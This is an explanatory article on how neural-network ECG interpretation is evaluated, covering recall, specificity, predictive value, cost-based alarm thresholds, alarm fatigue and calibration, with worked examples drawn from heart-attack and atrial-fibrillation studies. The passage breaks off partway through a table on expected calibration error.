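# Uncertainty-aware ECG diagnosis: predictive entropy, recall and the cost of missed heart conditions

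## How a computer reads an ECG and how its mistakes are counted

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Hospital ECG machines usually print an automatic interpretation next to the trace, and newer software uses neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Both kinds of software usually return an answer for any recording, even one that is noisy, ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. As a result, the software sometimes reports with high confidence that a seriously ill patient is healthy.

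Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms*, collected the cases of 42 patients whose heart attacks doctors had traced to an acute blockage of a coronary artery. The rule-based software in the ECG machines labelled the first recording normal, or normal apart from a harmless detail, in 37 of them. A neural network sold as Queen of Hearts correctly flagged a blockage in 34 of the 42. But for six patients its output was "Not OMI with high confidence" (OMI stands for occlusion myocardial infarction, a heart attack from a blocked artery). In two of the six, the network gave a confident and correct alarm on a second recording. In another, it gave the same wrong result on three consecutive recordings. These figures are not miss rates, because most of the cases came from a teaching blog and each was included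 because an expert had spotted the heart attack on a trace that the older software labelled normal. One of the authors works for the company that makes the network.

### What the recording contains

Each heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that spreads through the heart muscle and leaves a regular pattern on the trace. A small bump, the P wave, marks activation of the upper chambers (the atria). The sharp spike after it, the QRS complex, marks activation of the lower chambers (the ventricles), and the T wave marks their recovery. A lead is a view of this activity from one angle. The standard hospital ECG has twelve leads, six from electrodes on the limbs and six from the chest. The review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* estimates that around 300 million ECGs are recorded worldwide each year, more than cardiologists can easily report on.

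A twelve-lead ECG records the heart from many angles, but only for about ten seconds. Other devices record for longer with fewer leads. Ward monitoring, or telemetry, follows a hospital patient's heart rate and rhythm continuously and sounds an alarm when it detects a possible problem. A Holter recorder is a small wearable box, usually with three leads, that runs for 24 to 48 hours while the patient goes about normal life. Cascino and Shea's *Ambulatory Electrocardiography (Holter and Event Monitors)* also describes adhesive patches that record for up to two weeks and implants that last for years. A smartwatch has a single lead. On an Apple Watch, the wearer rests a finger of the right hand on the crown for 30 seconds while the watch measures the voltage between the two arms. Many watches also check the pulse with a light sensor under the case, but this is not an ECG.

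This trade-off matters because abnormal rhythms can come and go. If a patient's heart beats normally during the ten-second recording in the clinic, the software can read the trace correctly and the patient still goes home undiagnosed. Measuring the software's uncertainty won't catch this, because the abnormal rhythm isn't in the recording. A watch's single lead can be enough to show an irregular rhythm, but it gives only one of the twelve views doctors use to look for a heart attack.

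Most of the relevant evidence on ECG software concerns atrial fibrillation, dangerous ventricular rhythms and heart attacks. Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular rhythm in which the atria quiver instead of contracting together. Clots can form there and cause a stroke. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 52.5 million people had AF in 2021. Dangerous ventricular rhythms start in the lower chambers, the ventricles. In ventricular tachycardia the ventricles beat too fast, often leaving too little time to fill properly. In ventricular fibrillation they stop pumping, which kills within minutes unless someone delivers a shock. A heart attack (myocardial infarction) usually happens when a clot blocks a coronary artery and starves part of the heart muscle. The textbook sign is a raised ST segment, the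 stretch of trace between the QRS complex and the T wave, but according to Karim and colleagues fewer than half of acute blockages raise it enough to meet the guideline criteria.

### From ten seconds of signal to a probability

A computer reads an ECG as a table of voltages. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used recordings of 7 to 10 seconds from a telehealth service in Brazil. They resampled each of the 12 leads to 400 measurements a second and padded the ends with zeros to reach 4,096 values per lead, so the network received about 49,000 numbers for each recording.

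Their network is convolutional, the type that dominates ECG work. Its first layer slides short filters along the signal, each one 16 samples long, or 40 milliseconds. A filter responds strongly wherever the signal matches its shape, which might be a steep upstroke or a flat stretch. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns while they shrink the time axis, and the last layer boils everything down to one score $z$ per diagnosis. The sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

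$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Training sets the values in the filters, starting from random numbers and adjusting them to reduce a penalty that grows steeply when the network gives a low probability to the correct answer. This network was trained on more than two million labelled recordings. Because the starting values are random, networks trained with identical settings perform slightly differently. Ribeiro and colleagues trained ten such networks, whose average precision (a summary of performance across thresholds) ranged from 0.946 to 0.961.

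This network has six outputs, one for each of six abnormalities, and they need not add up to 1. A patient can have both AF and a block in the heart's electrical pathways, and then both outputs should be high. This is called multi-label output, and it suits ECGs because diagnoses often occur together. In PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs that cardiologists have annotated, 5,158 of 21,837 recordings, nearly a quarter, fall into two or more of five broad diagnostic classes (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*).

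The alternative is a softmax output, which divides a total probability of 1 among all the classes:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a patient has two conditions, each with a score of 2, and a third candidate scores −3. The sigmoid gives each real condition a probability of 0.88. The softmax gives each just under 0.5, which looks like indecision although the network has strong evidence for both. The softmax is reasonable when the classes exclude one another, as the main rhythms mostly do. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) uses it for recordings that last several days. The system cuts the signal into ten-second windows, computes a probability distribution over rhythm classes for each window (with one class for noise or unspecified signal), and combines the results into a report. The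 choice between sigmoid and softmax also affects predictive entropy, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty, which is calculated from these probabilities.

*Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares the 41 ranked entries in a 2020 competition to build ECG-reading software. Twenty-four entries, including all of the top ten, used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each diagnosis. This is only a correlation, since the teams differed in many other ways, but it fits the argument that separate classifiers suit ECGs because a patient can have several diagnoses at once.

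The system raises an alarm when the network's probability is at or above a decision threshold, and clears the patient when it is below. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to two people with AF, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three people without it. A threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two AF patients and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.25 catches both, still with one false alarm. Hong and colleagues describe teams that set lower thresholds for rare diagnoses, because networks tend to give low probabilities to conditions that are rare in their training data. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

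### The four outcomes

With a threshold in place, every reading ends in one of four ways:

- a true positive: the patient has the condition and the system raises an alarm;
- a false negative, or miss: the patient has the condition and the system clears them;
- a false positive, or false alarm: the patient does not have the condition and the system raises an alarm;
- a true negative: the patient does not have the condition and the system clears them.

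Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of each, the three rates that matter most are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the system detects. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system clears. Positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by the system who have the condition. Each measure divides by a different group of people, and confusing these groups is a common cause of misunderstanding about diagnostic accuracy.

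The AF results of Ribeiro and colleagues show why a single rate is not enough to judge a network. Their test set had 827 patients, 13 of them with AF. The network found 10 of the 13 and raised no false alarms, so its recall was 77% and its positive predictive value 100%. Two fifth-year medical students, who split the same recordings between them, found 12 of the 13 but raised 9 false alarms, so their recall was 92% and their positive predictive value 57%. The network had the higher F1, an average of recall and positive predictive value that is low if either is low, and the researchers had chosen its threshold to maximise F1. But a higher F1 does not help the two additional patients the network missed. The sample is also so small that finding one more patient would have raised the network's recall from 77% to 85%.

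Misses and false alarms are both common in ordinary practice. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, checked one commercial machine's readings of 526 adults with heart complaints and judged about 39% of them wrong. Of the 193 misreadings they sorted, 112 missed something and 111 reported something that was not there; 30 of the 193 did both. For example, the machine read a 70-year-old woman's atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm with conduction blocks, and it reported atrial fibrillation in a 78-year-old man who had only a mild conduction delay.

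### Ten thousand people

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people for AF, 1% of them have it, and the software has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100 people with AF, the software finds 95 and misses 5. Of the 9,900 without it, the software clears 9,405 and raises a false alarm for the other 495. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are right. The positive predictive value is therefore 95/590, or 16%, so about five out of six people who get an alarm do not have AF.

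Both assumptions are realistic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* (Shahid, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 studies of the watch and found a recall of 94.8% and a specificity of 95%. For the 1%, *Screening for atrial fibrillation* cites a systematic review in which one-off checks found new AF in 1.4% of people aged 65 and over, and a general-practice trial that found 19 new cases among 1,805 people, or 1.1%.

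What drives the result is prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. In general,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{recall}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{recall}\times\text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Here is the same software, with recall and specificity both still 95%, in four groups of 10,000 people:

| Share with AF | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
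|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 47% | 4,465 | 235 | 265 | 94% |

The last row uses the prevalence in the studies that Shahid and colleagues pooled, many of them in patients already in hospital for AF or another heart problem. An alarm is nearly always right at that prevalence, but nearly always wrong on the wrist of a healthy young person. Barrera and colleagues pooled 26 smartwatch studies and found a recall of 95%, a specificity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 92.5%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and specificity give a positive predictive value of only 24%, and Barrera and colleagues warn that results in low-prevalence groups may differ.

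Raising specificity improves the positive predictive value here more than raising recall does. If specificity in the 1% group rose from 95% to 99%, false alarms would fall from 495 to 99 and almost half of all alarms would be correct. Perfect recall with specificity still at 95% would only raise the positive predictive value from 16% to 17%.

The table also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which may not be true. Seven of the eleven studies in the Apple Watch review had a high risk of bias in how they chose patients, often because the researchers already knew who had AF. Established, continuous AF is probably easier to detect than the short or early episodes that screening is meant to find.

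Continuous monitoring makes the false-alarm problem worse because the software reads the same person's ECG repeatedly. A day of recording contains 8,640 ten-second windows, so with a specificity of 99% per window, a patient whose ECG stays normal would set off about 86 false alarms a day. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) cites estimates that 68% to 99% of alarms on hospital wards are false or need no action. Movement is one cause, since shaking the electrodes can produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia. Nurses who hear such alarms all day become less responsive to them and may miss a real one.

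### AUC and the public datasets

Recall and specificity both depend on the threshold, so researchers often want one number that does not. One such number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the share of people without the condition who get a false alarm, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

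The five people from the threshold example form six pairs of one person with AF and one without. The person with AF has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags anyone. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold or believable probabilities. The AUC of 0.96 that Shahid and colleagues report for the Apple Watch calls for extra caution because it comes from a curve fitted through the results of separate studies, not from moving the threshold on one device.

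ECG research often uses two public datasets, PTB-XL and the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. PTB-XL holds ten-second, twelve-lead recordings, labelled from a set of 71 statements about rhythm, waveform and diagnosis. The version that *ECG-image-database* describes has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, slightly fewer than in the first release. MIT-BIH has 48 two-lead, 30-minute recordings from 47 patients, with labels for individual heartbeats.

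These designs limit what a score on either dataset can mean. Thousands of beats from one patient resemble each other, so software could detect 95% of the abnormal beats in MIT-BIH and still miss nearly all of one patient's. In PTB-XL, 1,514 of the original 21,837 recordings (7%) show AF. A positive predictive value for AF measured there would be too high for a screening programme where only 1% of recordings show AF, even if recall and specificity stayed the same.

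## Recall: why a missed emergency usually costs more than a false alarm

Counting misses and false alarms does not settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. For emergencies, the usual view is that software should catch nearly everyone and leave doctors to sort out the false alarms. That view depends on four premises:

1. The condition is dangerous.
2. Early treatment improves the outcome.
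3. A false alarm is cheap to correct.
4. Someone acts on the alarm.

If all four hold, the system should raise an alarm even when the probability of disease is low. They hold to different degrees for an irregular pulse on a watch, chest pain in an emergency department and a defibrillator about to deliver a shock, so no single alarm threshold suits all three situations.

### From costs to a threshold

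Suppose the network gives a patient a probability $p$ of having the condition. Write $C_{FN}$ for the harm of a miss and $C_{FP}$ for the harm of a false alarm, each measured against what the right decision would have led to. If the system raises an alarm, it does harm only if the patient is healthy, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If it clears the patient, it does harm only if the patient is ill, and the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. The alarm is the better choice when

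$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the cost-based threshold:

$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The alarm threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1+19), or 0.05. Among 100 patients who each have a 0.05 probability of having the condition, on average five have it and 95 do not. Raising an alarm for all of them would catch one patient for every 19 false alarms, which is the break-even point. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, and a threshold of 0.25 treats a miss as three times as bad.

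The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If a network predicts a 5% chance of an emergency in cases where the true rate is 1%, it will raise far too many alarms. The next section covers calibration, the check for this error. A cost-based threshold also doesn't guarantee any particular recall, so a hospital that wants a stated limit on its miss rate needs a different method, conformal prediction.

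In the screening example from the previous section, the software tested 10,000 people, 100 of whom had AF, with 95% recall and 95% specificity. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 99% and cuts specificity to 85%. The software then finds 4 more patients (99 instead of 95) but raises 990 more false alarms (1,485 instead of 495), or about 248 for each extra patient. If each miss counts as 19 false alarms, the lower threshold is worse, because the total rises from 590 (5 misses and 495 false alarms) to 1,504 (1 miss and 1,485 false alarms).

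The same change adds fewer false alarms per extra patient found in a sicker group. If 10% of the 10,000 people had AF, the lower threshold would find 40 more patients and add 900 false alarms, or 22.5 for each extra patient. Whether higher recall is worth the extra false alarms therefore depends on who is being tested as well as on how bad a miss is.

The four premises all enter through the two costs. Let $B$ be the benefit a sick patient gets from early treatment, and let $a$ be the probability that someone responds to the alarm in time. An alarm then saves $aB$ on average, and the threshold becomes

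$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+aB}$$

If $B$ is 19 times $C_{FP}$ and staff always respond, the threshold is 0.05. If they respond half the time, it rises to about 0.10. If treatment does nothing, $B$ is zero and no probability below 1 justifies an alarm.

### Danger and the value of speed

Ventricular fibrillation easily meets the first two premises. AF meets them less clearly because its main danger is a stroke at some point over the following years, so if one ECG misses it, there is often time for another test. The cost of a miss in the formula is the harm from missing the disease on this ECG, which can be much smaller than the harm from never finding it.

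The case for treating heart attacks quickly is strong but partly indirect. The most urgent kind in current guidelines is the ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), named after the raised ST segment on the ECG. Doctors treat it by inserting a thin tube to open the blocked artery with a balloon and a stent. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), death rates are three times as high when blood flow returns after more than 90 minutes. Delay probably does not explain the whole difference, because patients who are harder to diagnose or already in worse condition may also wait longer.

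Whether AI detection saves lives is a separate question, which the randomised trial DIFOCCULT-3 addresses. It enrolled 6,000 patients at 18 hospitals in Turkey, and its main outcome is death within a year. The trial compares the usual practice of classifying heart attacks by ST elevation with classifying them by whether the artery is blocked, supported by the Queen of Hearts network. Powerful Medical, which makes the network, reports in *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* that patients in the AI-guided group had their arteries reopened up to five hours sooner and had better short-term outcomes. The company expected the long-term survival results during 2026. Even a positive result would not show how much the software contributed, because the trial also changes the treatment rule.

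Faster diagnosis does not always help patients. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* reports as its main finding that such support did not improve patient outcomes. The release covers diagnostic support in general, not ECG reading in particular, but it is a reason to keep $B$ and recall separate, because a system can find more patients without improving their outcomes.

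### Alarms on the ward

A nurse on a monitored ward can deal with a single false alarm quickly by looking at the screen, seeing that the patient is moving, and silencing it. False alarms become a problem when there are many of them.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms by hand and judged 89% of them false.

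Monitoring outside hospital has a similar problem. *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification* (Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) cites an estimate that false positives make up almost 60% of the transmissions from implanted ECG recorders, and someone in a clinic has to open each one.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to see whether needless alarms slowed their responses. Of the clinical alarms, 99% on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, and nurses with many alarms may have had busier shifts. Still, the term alarm fatigue describes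 this pattern.

The simple cost formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, so it leaves out alarm fatigue. On a ward, each extra false alarm also lowers $a$, the chance that someone responds to the next real one. Lowering the threshold can therefore raise the software's recall while reducing the number of patients who get help in time.

### Needless trips to the catheter laboratory

A false alarm for a heart attack takes up far more than the moment needed to check a screen. Activating the catheter laboratory calls in a specialist team, often at night, and may take them away from another patient. The patient wrongly flagged has an invasive procedure with X-rays, an injected dye and some risk of bleeding.

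Estimates of how often the emergency protocol is activated needlessly vary. The American College of Cardiology release describes a US registry study of 1,032 patients whose suspected STEMI triggered the protocol at three hospitals. Angiography (X-ray images of the arteries) and blood tests confirmed STEMI in 601 of them, so 431 activations, or 42%, were false. Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts AI ECG* gives the usual range as 25% to 40%.

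The false alarm rate depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Powerful Medical's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Powered ECG Analysis* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a larger registry study, which covered 2,523 activations in the United States. In 447 of them (17.7%), doctors found no artery responsible for a heart attack. But 314 of those patients had damage to the heart muscle from causes such as inflammation or a sudden stress-related weakening of the heart. Only 133 patients (5.3%) had no heart attack of any kind. For many of the 314, the angiogram was useful because it ruled out a blockage in someone who was seriously ill.

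Hospitals can cut needless activations by cancelling doubtful ones, but they then risk missing an emergency. *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts* concerns a network in which doctors review alerts remotely and cancel some of them. Its premise is that some patients whose alerts are cancelled may have a blocked artery that needs urgent treatment.

### The defibrillator, where a false positive can kill

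Automated external defibrillators, found in stations and offices, analyze a collapsed person's ECG and decide whether to advise a shock. The third premise fails completely here, because a shock to a normally beating heart can cause ventricular fibrillation, and the bystander using the device usually can't read an ECG and so can't correct the mistake.

A miss is also terrible, but rescuers continue chest compressions and the device analyses the rhythm again about every two minutes, so it may still advise a shock it missed the first time. If a wrong shock is worse than a delayed one, $C_{FP}$ exceeds $C_{FN}$ and the threshold rises above 0.5.

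The American Heart Association's performance goals fit this reasoning. Kerber, Becker and colleagues (1997), in *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation*, set them out by rhythm:

| Rhythm | Right decision | Share the device should get right |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | More than 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | More than 75% |
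| Normal rhythm | No shock | More than 99% |
| Flat line | No shock | More than 95% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | More than 95% |

Required specificity is higher than required recall, although a missed emergency usually does more harm than a false alarm, which would suggest the opposite. The recall goal is lower for ventricular tachycardia, which is easier to confuse with fast rhythms that a shock would not help.

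An implanted defibrillator raises the same issue in a patient who may be awake. It automatically delivers rapid pacing or a shock when the heart rate crosses a programmed limit. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different settings. Conventional devices began treatment at 170 beats a minute, while those in one of the other groups began at 200. Over an average of 1.4 years, the higher limit cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and of death by 55%. This is rare experimental evidence that a less sensitive detector can be better for patients. Part of the reason may be that many fast rhythms stop without treatment, so leaving them untreated does little harm.

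### A prospective test in Utrecht

Triage of ordinary hospital ECGs fits the four premises more closely. A flagged recording goes to a cardiologist, who can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* (van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues, 2023) tested a triage network at University Medical Center Utrecht. The network was trained on 336,835 ECGs to sort recordings into four classes: normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute and acute. An acute result means that a cardiologist should look at the recording immediately.

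The study covered adults who had an ECG outside the cardiology department in October 2019. The researchers excluded 48 of the 1,061 eligible patients because the reading doctor had marked the signal as too poor, and analysed the first ECG of the other 1,013. They compared the class the network assigned with one based on the patient's final diagnosis, which drew on blood tests, angiography and earlier ECGs. The treating doctors never saw the network's output.

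For the acute class, recall was 0.96, specificity 0.94 and positive predictive value 0.27. The network flagged 82 patients, so about 22 alarms were correct and about 60 were false. It missed one acute patient, who had chest pain, an atypical ST elevation and a narrowed coronary artery. The study had only about 23 acute patients, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 0.78 to nearly 1.

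The high recall was partly a design choice, because the researchers penalised the network more heavily during training for under-rating an acute ECG. They argue that the resulting false alarms are tolerable because they make up only 5.9% of all ECGs, though nearly three in four urgent calls to the cardiologist on call would be false alarms. For alarm fatigue, the number of false alarms a day probably matters more than either percentage. Sixty in a month is about two a day for the whole hospital outside cardiology, compared with 187 audible alarms a day for one intensive care bed.

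Many of these alarms would also have been easy to dismiss. No cardiologist had been involved in 27 of the 82 flagged cases, and in 15 of those 27 the abnormality matched the patient's earlier ECGs. The network could not make that comparison because it processed one recording at a time.

Two features of the design inflate the recall figure. An acute label generally required a visible change on the ECG, so patients whose heart attack left no trace on it do not count as misses. The calculation also excludes the 48 poor recordings. If acute disease were as common among those 48 patients as among the rest, one of them would have had an acute condition, and software in daily use would have to handle that recording.

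Because the network's output was hidden from doctors, the study measured accuracy but did not test the fourth premise. It does not show whether doctors would have acted on the alarms, or how soon they would have begun to ignore them. Van de Leur and colleagues name a randomised trial as the next step, and suggest adding uncertainty estimates to identify the cases the network is likely to get wrong.

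### Heart attack detection in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on AI and emergency ECGs concerns blocked coronary arteries, and much of it tests Queen of Hearts. Besides the two US registries, this work includes a single-centre study of 304 activations, summarised in Powerful Medical's *An AI Model for Electrocardiogram Detection of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, and a prospective study of 1,490 patients in Bolzano, Italy, announced by the European Society of Cardiology (2026) in March. The Bolzano patients had heart attack symptoms but no ST elevation on their first ECG, and their doctors used a smartphone-based AI reader.

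| Patients | Recall, AI | Recall, comparison | Specificity, AI | Specificity, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 US activations | 92% | 71% (standard triage, first ECG) | about 81% | not comparable |
| 304 activations, one centre | 89% | 68% (ST-elevation criteria) | 73% | 52% |
| 2,523 US activations | 94% | not given | 80% (patients with no heart attack) | not given |
| 1,490 without ST elevation, Bolzano | 77% | not given | 99% | not given |

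In the first registry, the AI flagged 553 of the 601 confirmed heart attacks on the first ECG, and standard triage recognised 427. The American College of Cardiology also gives a "false positive rate" of 7.9% for the AI and 41.8% for standard triage. The 41.8% is the 431 false activations divided by all 1,032 patients, whereas a false positive rate usually divides by only the people without the condition. If the 7.9% was also calculated over all patients, the AI raised about 82 false alarms among the 431 patients without a confirmed STEMI. This gives a usual false positive rate of 19%, from which the table's 81% specificity is derived.

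That registry included only patients who had already triggered an activation. It left out patients whose blocked artery no doctor suspected, so how many of them the AI would have caught is unknown. The analysis was also retrospective. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli urged caution because the developers had built the model to detect blocked arteries, not STEMI itself, and he asked for prospective tests in more varied populations.

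The 304-patient study also excluded about a third of the 454 activations it screened, under preset criteria or because the ECG was of poor quality. Its results therefore describe how the network performed on recordings that someone had already judged readable.

In the Bolzano data, the AI flagged 108 patients, 17 of whom did not have a blocked artery, and missed 27 who did. It therefore found 91 of the 118 patients with a blockage, a recall of 77%. The release compares 84% for the AI with 42% for human readers. Those numbers match 91 out of 108 and 118 out of 283, where 283 is the number of patients whom doctors sent for angiography. They are positive predictive values, so they do not show that doctors missed more blockages than the AI did.

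Recall falls where the ECG signs are subtle. It was 89% to 94% in patients whom doctors had already sent to the catheter laboratory and 77% in Bolzano, where nobody had ST elevation. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Powerful Medical, 2026) reports that, among 474 suspected cases at one hospital, the network flagged only 66% of the blockages that did not meet the STEMI criteria. Its summary also gives 90% recall, 93.2% specificity and 89.4% accuracy overall. These three figures cannot all describe the same patients, because accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity and must lie between them.

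There is less evidence on tools from other makers. Crawford summarises a South Korean multicentre study of a different AI reader, which had an AUC of 0.95 for STEMI and 0.90 for heart attacks without ST elevation, so it too performed better on STEMI.

In September 2026 Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* limits the tool to patients aged 22 or over who have symptoms of a possible heart attack and whose first ECG a clinician has read as low or indeterminate risk. A cardiology specialist should review the tool's findings. A negative result does not exclude a heart attack, and staff should not change standard care because of one.

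These conditions deal with low recall by letting the software add alarms but not cancel them. This is sensible because the target patients resemble those in whom the software missed between a quarter and a third of blockages. The rule also limits what the authorised tool can achieve. Powerful Medical advertises fewer false activations of the catheter laboratory, but the software can prevent an activation only if someone decides against it because of a negative result, which the US indications rule out.

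### Moving the threshold and improving the model

When the alarm threshold is lowered, every patient above the old threshold is also above the new one, so the system keeps all its earlier alarms, right and wrong, and may add more of both. Recall therefore stays the same or rises, while specificity stays the same or falls. Reducing missed emergencies and false alarms at the same time requires a model that ranks patients better.

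The 304-patient study shows such a gain, since the network had higher recall and higher specificity than the ST-elevation criteria. In the Utrecht study, the network also improved on both counts. The older rule-based software rated 73 patients as less urgent than their final diagnosis warranted and 155 as more urgent, and the network reduced these numbers to 59 and 102. A system that makes fewer errors of both kinds is the better choice, however much worse one kind of error is than the other.

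In Bolzano, doctors sent 283 patients for angiography, and 165 of them had no blocked artery. Sending only the patients flagged by the AI would have avoided 148 of these needless procedures but missed 27 blockages. That is 5.5 procedures avoided for each miss, so relying on the AI alone would be better only if a miss were less than 5.5 times as bad as a needless angiogram. Few cardiologists would consider a missed blockage so minor. Doctors could avoid this trade-off by using the AI to bring forward angiography for the 91 patients whose blockages it found and giving everyone else the usual blood tests.

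Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a network that classifies the heart rhythm in 30-second windows. One processes each window alone, and the other processes many consecutive windows together, which helps because AF can be easier to recognise over several minutes. They fixed recall by setting each version's threshold to detect 90% of AF. On a dataset from 11,000 patients, specificity was 90.3% with single windows and 98.7% with 30 windows, or 15 minutes of signal.

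In 10,000 windows of which 1% contain AF, both versions would find 90 of the 100 affected windows, but false alarms would drop from about 957 to about 130. Specificity did not rise steadily with the number of windows used. It was 90.5% with 10 windows, 96.5% with 20 and 96.1% with 40, so the best figure is probably partly due to chance. The gain also requires a long recording, and a ten-second hospital ECG is too short. The AUC for AF rose only from 0.993 to 0.994, even though false alarms at the chosen recall fell to about a seventh.

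## Calibration: when a stated probability can be acted on

The cost-based threshold from the previous section turns a probability into a decision, so it works only if the probability is right. A model is calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a probability $p$, a fraction $p$ have the condition. Write $Y=1$ for a patient who has the condition and $f(X)$ for the probability the model computes from the recording $X$. Calibration then means that

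$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that the model produces. Of 200 patients given 3%, about six should turn out to be ill. Nobody can check this for one patient, who either has the condition or doesn't, so calibration always describes a group.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Suppose an emergency department runs a model on 1,000 ECGs. The model gives 200 patients a 3% probability of an emergency, but 24 of them (12%) have one. It gives the other 800 a 0.25% probability, but 8 of them (1%) have one. Every probability is a quarter of the true risk, so with an alarm threshold of 5% the model flags nobody and misses all 32 emergencies. If it had given the correct probabilities of 12% and 1%, it would have flagged the 200 higher-risk patients and caught 24 of the 32 emergencies.

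A threshold of 0.05 implies that each miss counts as 19 false alarms. With that weighting, the miscalibrated probabilities lead to errors equivalent to 608 false alarms (32 misses), and the calibrated ones to errors equivalent to 328 (8 misses and 176 false alarms). The AUC is 0.78 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the patients. Even a model that ranks patients perfectly can still miss every sick patient. If it gives 4% to every sick patient and 1% to everyone else, its AUC is 1, but it flags no one at a threshold of 0.05.

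A model that gives all 1,000 patients a probability of 3.2%, the overall rate in this group, is perfectly calibrated for the group but useless, because it can't tell one patient from another. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any model that always outputs the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. A probability is safe to act on only if the model both separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients and gives probabilities that match observed rates.

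### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort recordings into bins by the model's probability, compare the average probability in each bin with the observed share of patients who have the condition, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share}_m-\text{average probability}_m\bigr|$$

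Here $n_m$ is the number of recordings in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses this form with ten bins of equal width. With three bins and 1,000 recordings, it works like this:

| Bin | Recordings | Average probability | Observed share | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 2% | 3% (27) | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 80 | 40% | 35% (28) | 0.05 | 0.004 |
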